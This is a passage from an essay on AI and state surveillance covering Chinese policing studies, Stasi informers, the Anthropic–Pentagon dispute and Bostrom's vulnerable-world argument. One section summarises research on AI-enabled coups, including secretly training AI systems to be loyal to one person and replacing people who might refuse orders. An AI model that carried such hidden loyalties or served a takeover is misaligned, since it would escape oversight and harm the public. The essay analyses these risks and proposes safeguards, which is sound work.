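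This calculation leaves out the cost of collecting and storing the messages. In China, messaging companies must give the authorities access, so collection is fairly cheap. Where people use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, the state has to break into a phone, seize it or get an informer into the conversation. Encryption is therefore a much bigger obstacle than the price of AI to a state that wants to read messages on a mass scale.

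### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best measurements of how such technology affects politics come from older systems in China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition in the 2010s, using 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies had given to facial-recognition companies. One police department in the north-east wanted a system covering at least 30 million people. The team matched the contracts with news records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 (the count is from ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*).

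Police in China bought more facial recognition in the three months after local unrest. This makes the technology's effect on protest hard to measure, because the places with the most AI also have the most protest. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to solve this problem. On days when people were protesting elsewhere in the country, local conditions such as rain and thunder affected whether a place had a protest too. The team could then compare the effect of the same protest-friendly weather in places where police had already bought a lot of AI and in places where they had not.

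The weather had about a quarter less effect on protests where the stock of police AI was one standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread between places) higher. It had about half as much effect where police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras without the software made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies. The lack of a clear effect from other public bodies' AI makes it less likely that well-run places simply had both more AI and fewer protests.

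A year after buying the technology, police departments were also hiring fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol, which is direct evidence that AI saves labour in policing. The result on protest is less certain than it sounds, because the simplest version of the estimate only just passes a loose statistical test, police did not choose at random where to install the systems, and Chinese censors affect which protests reach the news. Beraja and colleagues checked several alternative explanations and do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

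They also found that companies that won police contracts after unrest produced about 49 per cent more software two years later, including products for shops and other private customers. These companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Repression at home may therefore help pay for surveillance systems that other governments can buy.

### Better information and more arrests

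A dictator who cannot tell determined opponents from mildly unhappy citizens has to keep everyone reasonably content, for example with public services. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that surveillance removes this need. If the police can identify the few people likely to organise a protest, arresting them is cheaper than buying the support of everyone who might join.

Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police system that China introduced in stages. The first stage consisted mostly of population databases and ways to track identity cards. About 40 prefectures finished it early and some 280 later, so Xu could compare how spending changed in the two groups. Counties with the system spent between 4 and 12 per cent more on public security than they otherwise would have. Their spending on welfare grew more slowly than elsewhere.

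The second stage added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts. The number of known political prisoners there rose by about 0.1 per county per year, compared with an average of 0.13, so it nearly doubled. That is about 60 extra prisoners a year across all the pilot areas, though the database Xu used includes only cases that became public. By 2017 the pilot areas no longer had more prisoners than the others. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most of the activists, or that people may have learned to avoid the cameras.

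The evidence on arrests is stronger than the evidence on public services, which is based partly on smaller harvests of grain and cotton. But if Xu is right, a dictator's better information makes life worse even for people the police never suspect. Other researchers had hoped that a dictator who knew what people wanted would give them more of it.

### What informers leave behind

Surveillance can do damage long after it ends. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) compared parts of East Germany where the Stasi had different numbers of spies per resident. Because the Stasi might have sent more spies to places that were already troubled, they compared areas on either side of administrative borders, where life was similar but the local Stasi offices had recruited at different rates.

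In areas where the Stasi had more spies, people trusted each other and public institutions less after Germany reunited. Incomes and self-employment were also lower, and unemployment was higher. People who cannot trust strangers find it harder to start a business. IZA's *The Long Shadow of Stasi Spying*, which summarises an earlier version of the study, reported that election turnout would have been 1.8 percentage points higher without spying, and that areas with more spies produced fewer patents.

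These findings may not carry over to AI. An informer was often a friend or colleague, and people who read their Stasi files after 1990 learned who had betrayed them. A program that reads messages involves no such betrayal, so it may do less harm to trust between neighbours. It may also provoke less resentment, which would make it more useful to a government that wants to stay in power.

### Language models in Chinese policing and censorship

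Police can use facial recognition to identify who attended a protest, and language models can screen what people say before one happens. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a database left unprotected on a Chinese server. It held 133,000 pieces of text for a language model to sort, with instructions to flag sensitive material about politics, social life and the military. One text complained about police officers extorting money from businesses. Another discussed the loss of power using the old saying that when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter. A language model can recognise that allusion, while a filter that looks for banned words would miss it. Nobody has established who owned the database, but its instructions mentioned "public opinion work", an official term for censorship and propaganda.

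OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had banned several accounts that appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for software that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of trips by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Another wanted help promoting a tool that would search foreign social media for political and religious content. OpenAI could not confirm that either system had been used.

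In February 2026, OpenAI described a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who had used ChatGPT to edit reports about a campaign to harass critics abroad. The reports mentioned hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts. If the reports were accurate, the campaign needed many people even with AI's help.

These cases show what Chinese officials and their suppliers want from language models, and some of what they have built. They do not show how much arrests have risen or protest has fallen as a result. The effect is probably larger than that of the systems Beraja and Xu studied, because language models can use almost any record, but there is no comparable measurement.

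### Bought data and number-plate cameras in the United States

American law restricts the government more when it takes citizens' data than when it buys the data. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. Federal agencies have instead bought location data that phone apps collect and brokers sell, and their lawyers argue that the ruling does not apply to purchases. AI lets agencies use far more of this data than their analysts could examine by hand, as it does with the messages they collect under Section 702.

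A company called Flock operates cameras that read number plates for thousands of American police forces, many of which let other forces search their records. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that local police had made more than 4,000 searches that appeared to be connected to immigration enforcement. Federal immigration officers had no contract with Flock at the time, but they could ask local officers to run searches for them. Several cities have since ended their Flock contracts.

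Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests people for deportation, has also been buying its own systems. In 2025 it gave the software company Palantir a $30 million contract to combine government records and help decide whom to deport. The same year, according to Wired, it planned to hire nearly 30 contractors to search social media for leads around the clock with the help of software. That is far fewer people than the Stasi's 2,192 postal officers. The contractors would look for particular people instead of reading everyone's posts, but the software could let them search far more material than 30 people could in 1989.

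In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) imagines how a federal government might combine such tools against protesters. In this scenario, agencies buy commercial data that links an anonymous social media account to a real name, because its owner once used it to log in to a delivery service. Fake accounts run by AI spend months gaining acceptance in the private groups where people organise. By the time the protest begins, cameras are set up to recognise the organisers.

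Ball presents this as a scenario and does not report that any agency has done it. He says that every part of it already exists, and that a government could at least argue in court that the law allows it. Ball helped to report Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about the NSA, which was then collecting more than it could analyse. When asked for successes, the agency could cite only its discovery of one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Ball that people still enjoy their liberties thanks to "the good fortune of incompetence".

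### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a legal dispute arose over what the US government may do with AI at home. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Pentagon then ordered its own offices to stop using Claude within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in defence work.

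The Pentagon argued that the limits were unnecessary because existing laws and military policies already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic might cut off its model at any time over its views on safety. Anthropic replied that it could not control a model once it was running on a classified network, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

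The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so there were two cases. In California, a federal judge ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in that case covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a product, and the judge held that it did not cover a supplier openly enforcing the terms of its contract. The judge also found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, according to EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026). EFF, a digital rights group, had supported Anthropic in court. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported that a Pentagon official responded that Anthropic was still a designated risk.

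On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the other case. This second law also covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate how a product works. The majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motives. The judges said they had no reason to doubt that those motives were good, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

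The ban on Claude in defence work therefore stands, although other parts of the government may still use it. Anthropic said after the September ruling that it was considering a further appeal. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal against the August ruling.

Both sides had a reasonable case. Voters can remove a government but not the management of a software company, and an army that depends on a supplier's approval has a weakness. But "all lawful uses" is a weak limit if the law allows agencies to buy records of where millions of people go and have AI analyse them. Congress wrote most of the relevant laws before this was possible. The public record of the dispute does not show that the Pentagon was planning mass surveillance of Americans.

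The episode also suggests that refusal by one company is a poor safeguard. A company that refuses to supply its model denies the state the labour of a whole workforce, whereas a Stasi clerk who refused to open letters withheld only their own. But the state can replace that labour by buying another company's model.

### Crime, public services and mistakes

Surveillance is also useful in the ways its defenders claim. London's police, for example, credit live facial recognition with many arrests. In 2018 police in Delhi used facial recognition to compare photographs of missing children with pictures of children in care homes, and reported nearly 3,000 matches in four days. A government that knows who lives where can deliver benefits, collect taxes and trace polluters more easily. Software can also monitor the police themselves by searching their body-camera recordings for signs of misconduct.

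Many people approve of AI surveillance. In a study published in 2021, Kostka and colleagues surveyed people in China, Germany, Britain and the United States and found that acceptance of facial recognition was highest in China and lowest in Germany. Some Chinese respondents may have been hiding their real views, and many may have known little about political uses of the technology. Still, governments do not always impose surveillance on an unwilling public, and people who fear crime more than they fear the police may ask for it.

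Errors seriously limit AI surveillance in a country with working courts. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams and held him for about 30 hours because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his old driving-licence photograph with a picture of a shoplifter. He sued, and in 2024 the city agreed not to arrest people based on facial recognition alone. In 2019 an Indian ministry told a court that the Delhi system was accurate less than 1 per cent of the time and could not distinguish boys from girls.

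A dictatorship can tolerate more mistakes than an honest court can. Suppose a country of 16 million has 1,600 people who might organise a protest. A model that finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would produce 1,440 correct names and about 160,000 false ones. No honest court could convict anyone on that evidence. But if an officer can check 50 names a day, 65 officers could go through the whole list in 50 days. The police could also frighten everyone on the list by questioning them.

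Poor data may be a more lasting problem for a dictator. People who know that software reads their messages stop writing what they think, or say it in person. The government then sees a calm population but can't tell whether people are content or only careful. East Germany's leaders had very detailed reports on the public mood, yet the speed of their fall surprised almost everyone. AI can detect some evasions, such as coded sayings, but it can't analyze unrecorded conversations.

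### Could a small group use AI to seize power?

Rulers have always needed other people's obedience. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, many soldiers carried out their orders slowly, and members of parliament got into the chamber and voted to end martial law within hours.

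Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, officials and analysts, a leader could replace people who might refuse orders with systems that obey. They also describe two other routes to a coup. Someone who helps build the systems could secretly train them to be loyal to one person, and those systems might later spread through the government and army. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's, and use it to plan a takeover or carry out cyberattacks.

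A conspiracy, like a hidden weapons project, is easier to keep secret when fewer people know about it. If each plotter has a 2 per cent chance of reporting the plot, the chance that nobody does is 13 per cent with 100 plotters and 82 per cent with ten.

The argument is strongest for a group that already controls the state and wants to keep it. It already has the police, the records and the cameras, and the Chinese studies suggest that even early AI helped such a group prevent some protests. Dictatorships that rely more on digital repression also tend to last longer, though nobody has shown that one causes the other. However, the political scientist Milan Svolik found that coups removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, while popular uprisings removed only about a tenth. AI would therefore do most for a dictator's survival by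 watching generals and ministers, but they are few enough for a secret police to watch already, and they know how the system works and some of them may control it.

Seizing power in a democracy would be much harder. A plotter would have to overcome courts, regional governments, a free press and armed forces with many separate commanders. No coup so far has depended on AI. Today's AI systems can find people and write orders, but people still have to carry out most of those orders. This would change if armies handed large parts of their work to autonomous weapons. Mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the two uses that Anthropic refused, are dangerous together because they replace the people a government would otherwise need to do the watching and shooting.

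Davidson and colleagues propose that governments and companies train AI systems to obey the law instead of any individual, let outsiders test them for hidden loyalties, and make sure no small group has sole control of the most capable ones. The September ruling makes the first proposal harder to carry out in the United States. The court was interpreting a procurement law, not considering coups. But under its reading, the Pentagon has grounds to exclude a supplier that trains a model to refuse some of the government's orders, whatever the reason for the training. Legislators who want military AI to refuse illegal orders would be safer writing that requirement into law than leaving it to the supplier.

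## Could monitoring everyone be justified to prevent catastrophe?

A government that can watch everyone can also control them, so it would need a very strong reason to build such a system. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, proposes one by asking what governments would have to do if a new technology let almost anyone destroy a city.

### Bostrom's argument

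Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck.

His main example changes a fact of physics. Real nuclear bombs need materials that are very hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government that learned of this could try to keep it secret, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover it. Nobody could confiscate all the world's glass, metal and batteries. Sooner or later some people would use the method, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

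The case for surveillance has four steps:

1. If technological development continues, it may at some point make mass destruction cheap and easy.
2. Among billions of people, a few will want to cause it even if it costs them their lives. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks they plausibly number more than one person in a million.
3. Punishment cannot deter these people, so the state has to stop them before they act. It can do this only by watching everyone closely enough to notice when somebody starts preparing an attack.
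4. A single country that refused to do this would endanger all the others, so some form of global governance has to make every country take part.

Bostrom leaves open whether a black ball exists, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that none does. As evidence that some people would use one, he points to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and to Al-Qaeda, which both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. He doubts that governments could solve the problem by reducing the number of such people, because a single attacker might be enough to devastate the world. He guesses that halving their number would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

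Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He chose this threshold because he thinks even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent events on that scale.

Bostrom offers one reason to build a global surveillance system, which is stronger the more likely a "black ball" is (a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it). He doesn't conclude that governments should build the system, and says he hasn't weighed this reason against other considerations, such as the danger of tyranny. Critics often miss this, and the paper's summary for policymakers makes it easy to miss by saying flatly that a general defence would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

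Domestic surveillance would do much less to prevent war between states. Bostrom discusses technologies that would give governments a strong reason to attack first, such as a reliable way to track missile submarines. Watching private citizens would not remove that reason. He notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on states that controlled their populations firmly enough to raise taxes, conscript soldiers and spread propaganda. Surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he thinks it could just as plausibly make conflict between states worse. His doubt seems justified, since a government can use its cameras to catch people who would expose its secret weapons projects.

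### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what complete surveillance might look like. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate without the inmate knowing. In Bostrom's scenario, everybody wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device worn around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive, including the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects.

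If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to an officer at a monitoring station. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors. The software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. Other people and AI systems watch for abuse by the officers.

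Bostrom says that monitoring everyone, at about $140 per person a year, would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. His arithmetic is about right. In 2019, the cost for about 7.7 billion people would have been $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2 per cent of world output at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion), or about 0.8 per cent after allowing for lower prices in poor countries. In 2026, with about 8.3 billion people and output of roughly $120 trillion, the share is close to 1 per cent even at market rates.

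The $140 is a supposition, though, and video is much more expensive to interpret than text. If a model examined one small image a second for 16 waking hours, at 250 tokens an image, it would process 14.4 million tokens a day. At $0.50 per million, the price used earlier to estimate the cost of reading everyone's messages, that would cost about $2,600 per person a year, nearly 19 times Bostrom's figure. Simpler software could discard most of the images first, and prices may keep falling, so $140 is not absurd. But even at $140, a country whose output is $700 a person would have to spend a fifth of it on the tags. Richer countries would have to pay, because a gap anywhere would defeat the purpose.

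### Eight million false alarms

Suppose the system watches 8 billion people, and one in a million is plotting mass destruction. It detects 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Number | Flagged | Missed or left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotters | 8,000 | 7,920 | 80 |
| Everyone else | About 8 billion | About 8 million | About 7.99 billion |

The system flags about 1,010 innocent people for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that if easy nuclear weapons had already destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To reach that ratio with the same detection rate, the system could flag at most 792,000 innocent people, so its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent.

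The result depends heavily on the number of plotters. If only one person in 100 million is plotting, there are 80 plotters in the world, and the original system would flag about 100,000 innocent people for each one it caught. The result also depends on the period the false-alarm rate covers. If 0.1 per cent is a daily rate, there would be 8 million false alarms every day, and an average person would set one off about every three years.

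Reviewing the alarms would take surprisingly few people. At ten minutes each, 8 million alarms a day would require about 167,000 officers working eight-hour shifts, which is less than twice the Stasi's full-time staff to cover the whole world. The harm to innocent people would depend on how officers responded, since a question through the tag is a nuisance but an arrest could ruin someone's life.

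Further checks could remove many of the errors. In a note, Bostrom suggests sending each suspicious video, with identities hidden, to 100 random citizens. The authorities would receive it only if at least 10 of the citizens thought it needed investigating. Suppose each citizen has a 5 per cent chance of suspecting an innocent person and a 20 per cent chance of suspecting a plotter. An innocent person's video would then reach the authorities about 3 per cent of the time, compared with over 99 per cent for a plotter's. After this check, fewer than 30 innocent people would remain for each plotter.

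That example assumes that citizens make their mistakes independently. They often wouldn't. A chemistry teacher preparing a demonstration, for example, might look alarming to nearly everyone. A plotter who knew what the software looked for could also learn to look ordinary.

The 80 plotters the system misses may be a bigger problem than the false alarms. If each destroyed a city, the world would lose 80 cities, but if any one of them could end civilisation, the system would be close to useless. To have a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 8,000, it could miss only about one plotter in 800,000. Engineers could not measure such a rate in advance, because they would have hardly any real plotters to test the system on. So although a weapon that kills billions at once would better justify surveillance, surveillance is a better defence against one that destroys a single city at a time.

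### Privacy and dependence on the watcher

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers one answer to defenders of surveillance who say that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear. He argues that freedom requires more than being left alone. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but he is still unfree because the master could change his mind. Pettit calls this condition domination.

Privacy protects people from domination by limiting what others can use against them. Someone whose whole life is on record depends on the goodwill of whoever holds the recordings, even if nobody ever plays them. Almost everyone has broken a minor law, said something cruel about a friend or visited a doctor about something embarrassing, so an official who wants to silence a critic needs only to search the critic's past. Blurring the recordings would spare people some embarrassment but would not protect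 them from an official who can remove the blur.

This objection does not rule out all surveillance. People already depend on police who carry guns and tax offices that know their incomes. For Pettit, power stops being domination when the people subject to it can effectively control it. The system's designers would therefore have to show that citizens could stop its operators from abusing it, which is much harder when the operators can watch every meeting where citizens might organise against them.

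### Do people censor themselves?

Surveillance may also change what innocent people do, which researchers call a chilling effect. They had a chance to measure it in June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks showed people around the world how much internet traffic the NSA was collecting. The legal scholar Jonathan Penney compared views of 48 sensitive Wikipedia articles before and after the leaks. Views of articles related to terrorism fell by 20 per cent, according to Literary Hub's *How Fear of Government Surveillance Influences Our Behavior*.

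In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to a later book, Penney concludes that NSA surveillance deterred tens of millions of people, perhaps more, from informing themselves freely. Page views can't establish that number because they don't show who stayed away or why, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out every other cause. But another team found a similar drop in Google searches for sensitive terms across 41 countries.

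Experiments give firmer evidence of cause and effect. Festic, Büchi and colleagues, in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 news articles over six weeks, each on a sensitive subject such as online dating or abortion. For each article, participants had a 70 per cent chance of getting a version that mentioned the collection of personal data. After reading that version, they rated their comfort with sharing an opinion on the subject 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale. They were also less willing to search for information about it. The effect would lower a 60 per cent chance of being willing to search to about 57 per cent.

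The consequences may be more serious in a dictatorship. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, where the government has repeatedly intercepted internet traffic. Reminding people that the government might see their online activity made them 3.3 percentage points less likely to answer sensitive political questions. The reduction was mostly among the better informed, at 6.1 points for people who followed foreign media and 0.9 points for everyone else.

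Karpa also told some people that encryption would keep their answers confidential, and this had no detectable effect. Even strong safeguards in a surveillance system cannot make people speak freely if they don't believe in them. Promises of privacy may be more credible in a country with independent courts.

These effects are small, which *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) says is typical of the research. But the experiments measured the effect of reminding people who already suspected they were being watched. In the Swiss study, people's sense of being watched averaged 3.69 out of 5 after the ordinary articles and 3.77 after the ones about data collection. Nobody has measured what happens when people who can still talk privately have to wear a camera. In a 2014 American survey that Festic and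 colleagues cite, people were more willing to discuss the Snowden leaks in person than on social media, but Bostrom's tag would record in-person conversations too.

Even a much larger chilling effect might be worth accepting to prevent a catastrophe. A disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity would kill about 1.2 billion people, so reducing its probability by one percentage point would save 12 million lives on average. Self-censorship alone probably couldn't outweigh that. The case against the system is stronger if its operators would use it for other purposes, or if it could itself cause a catastrophe.

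### From bombs to ordinary crime

Bostrom's argument supports only a narrow power to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes. But he also expects the Panopticon to save money overall, because police could use it to nearly eliminate many kinds of crime. So the system would have other purposes from the start, and its budget might depend on them.

Officials would soon find that the system worked far better for almost any other purpose than for the one it was built for, which would encourage them to use it more widely. Suppose that 1 per cent of people are breaking a particular law, such as one against tax evasion. With the same error rates as before, the system would flag 79 million offenders and 8 million innocent people. Ten out of eleven alarms would be correct, compared with one in a thousand for plotters of mass destruction.

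A government can quickly change its mind about how it will use people's data, as Singapore's did. In 2020 it introduced TraceTogether, a contact-tracing system for COVID-19, and assured people that it would use the data only for that purpose. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations under an existing law. They had already done so in a murder case. After public anger, parliament limited police use of the data to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime.

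Singapore's change was open and limited, and many people would think it reasonable to use the data to catch a murderer. But each extension can be reasonable by itself, and the next one costs little once a government has paid for the cameras. American police similarly searched data from their number-plate cameras for immigration enforcement. A rule against new uses is therefore more likely to hold if the system never collects the data those uses would need.

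### A tyranny that lasts

The worst outcome would be for a tyrant to take over the system and never lose it. The economist Bryan Caplan discussed this risk in a chapter he previewed for Econlib (2005). He wrote that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they didn't last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let its people resume fairly normal lives after Mao died.

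A world government with complete surveillance might avoid such a relaxation. It could identify potential reformers before they gained power, and its subjects would have no freer country to flee to or compare with their own. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that no past regime came close to this degree of control. It suggests that AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons might soon make it possible, although it considers this less likely than some other global catastrophes.

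In a passage he later quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He worried, among other things, that exaggerated fears of doom would persuade countries to unite under such a government. He admitted that the figure involved guesswork and said he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger.

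Suppose, for illustration, that surveillance would reduce the chance of a devastating attack this century from 10 to 2 per cent but raise the chance of a lasting world tyranny from 1 to 5 per cent. The first change is twice as large as the second, so the system would be worth building only if the tyranny were less than twice as bad as the attack. If the attack killed 15 per cent of the world's people, that would be terrible, but the world could probably recover. A tyranny of a thousand years would cover about 40 generations, so on these numbers the system would do more harm than good.

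Bostrom replies that a weapon of the kind he fears might give only hours or days of warning, too little time to build a surveillance system. Governments that waited for the first attacks might also build a more dangerous system in a panic than they would have built in a calm period. He therefore considers building the system early and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that home cameras meant for use only with a warrant could fall into the wrong hands.

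His reply is partly persuasive, because governments do pass bad laws in emergencies. But a standby surveillance system would be dangerous for as long as it existed, even if the catastrophic technology it was meant to guard against never appeared. Governments could instead prepare the legal safeguards and test the privacy technology without putting cameras in everyone's home.

Tyranny might also create more of the people whom surveillance is meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of this group, the "apocalyptic residual". He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who loses her father in China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The novel is not evidence of how common such people are. If the effect doubled the number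 of plotters from 8,000 to 16,000, a system that caught 99 per cent would miss 160, still far fewer than the 8,000 who would be free to act without surveillance. A system that caught only half would miss 8,000, the same number as with no surveillance.

### Defences instead of surveillance

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that new inventions can protect people from dangerous ones. Better vaccines, protective masks and stronger immune systems could all make an engineered disease less deadly. The essay compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where each black ball is a dangerous invention and has a white ball as its antidote. If an urn contains one of each and people draw them one at a time, the black ball has a 50 per cent chance of coming first, but if they draw both at once, they have the antidote from the start. The essay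 concludes that faster and broader research can make the world safer.

The model leaves out the time between discovering an antidote and using it. An attacker may need to release a disease only once, while defenders may have to protect billions of people. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020 and had an approved vaccine by December. That was extraordinarily fast, but at the end of 2021 about four in ten people worldwide had still not received a dose. Some weapons may also have no antidote. The essay suggests blast-resistant buildings as protection against nuclear weapons that are easy to make, which seems a poor substitute for preventing the explosions.

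Defences such as cleaner indoor air and stockpiles of masks would also help against natural diseases, and a tyrant could do little harm with them. Bostrom supports work on such defences but thinks it would not be enough if attack were permanently easier than defence.

Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that researchers know which lines of work might lead to a black ball. He argues that good mechanics can repair a car without monitoring every part because they know which parts tend to fail. Such a map would let governments concentrate on a few dangerous fields. But attackers could also use it to decide where to look, and nobody knows how to draw it reliably.

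Where an attack needs rare skills or equipment, governments can monitor the people who have them instead of everyone. Bostrom mentions background checks in some biology laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that fewer people own the machines. If a million people had the necessary access and one of them was a plotter, the detector from the earlier example would still flag about a thousand innocent people for one plotter, but the worldwide total would be a thousand instead of 8 million. Nuclear safeguards similarly concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium. Targeted monitoring would fail only if the dangerous method used things that everyone has, as in Bostrom's example of glass, metal and batteries.

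### Could AI read everything and report only threats?

Human censors remember what they read and can gossip about it or use it for blackmail. An AI system could read a message, find no threat and delete its record, so that no person learned what the message said. American law already treats some similarly limited inspections leniently. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that having a dog sniff luggage for drugs was not a search under the Constitution, partly because the sniff reveals only whether drugs are present.

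An AI reader that worked this way would be much less intrusive than a room full of officers, and it might reduce self-censorship if people came to trust it. But unlike a trained dog, an AI system could start detecting political pamphlets overnight, because an operator can change its definition of a threat by editing a sentence. The AI reader would also make mistakes, and each false alarm would expose an innocent person's private life to an officer.

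The operator must therefore not be able to change the instructions alone, and outsiders must be able to check which version is running. The sealed records and neutral computers proposed for checking data centres could help with this, but they would not settle who decides what counts as a threat.

### Watching the watchers

The science-fiction writer David Brin, in *The Transparent Society* (1998), proposed making surveillance mutual. He thought cameras would spread regardless of the law, and asked readers to imagine two cities full of them. Only the police can see the pictures in the first city, while any citizen in the second can look through any public camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin preferred the second city because its citizens could hold the police to account.

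The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that equal access to information does not create equal power. If a police officer demands to see your identity card, seeing the officer's card in return doesn't give you equal power, because only the officer can arrest you.

Watching the police helps when courts or voters are willing to act on what people see. In 1991 a bystander filmed Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King, but the following year a jury acquitted the four officers on nearly all charges. In 2020 the Minneapolis police first described George Floyd's death as a "medical incident". A teenager's video showed an officer kneeling on his neck, and a court later convicted the officer of murder.

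Complete openness would also be dangerous in the situation that worries Bostrom. If everyone could look into every laboratory, plotters could learn how to make the weapon and watch the police coming for them. Stalkers could follow their victims. A narrower version of Brin's idea would let the public see what the operators do, but not everyone's private life. The public could see how many people the system flagged, why, and how many turned out to be innocent. People it had wrongly flagged could later see their own files.

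### Courts, audits and divided control

A court could require a warrant before an officer saw anyone's recordings. The American court that approves wiretaps on suspected foreign agents shows the weakness of doing this in secret. Between 1979 and 2012, its judges normally heard only the government's side, and they approved more than 33,000 applications and refused about a dozen. The low number of refusals doesn't prove that the judges were careless, because they sent some applications back for changes and officials may have held back weak ones.

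Audits later found problems that the court had missed. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors and omissions in applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The inspector general then reviewed 29 other applications. The FBI could not produce supporting files for four, and his staff found apparent errors in all of the other 25. A surveillance court would need routine audits like these, and a lawyer to argue against the government in each case.

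Auditors could also test the system by having some volunteers act like plotters and others like lawful protesters, without telling the operators who the volunteers were. If the system secretly flagged 1 per cent of protesters, a test with 500 volunteers acting as protesters would have a better than 99 per cent chance of detecting this. The auditors would need access to the system's complete records, because a dishonest operator would keep a separate list.

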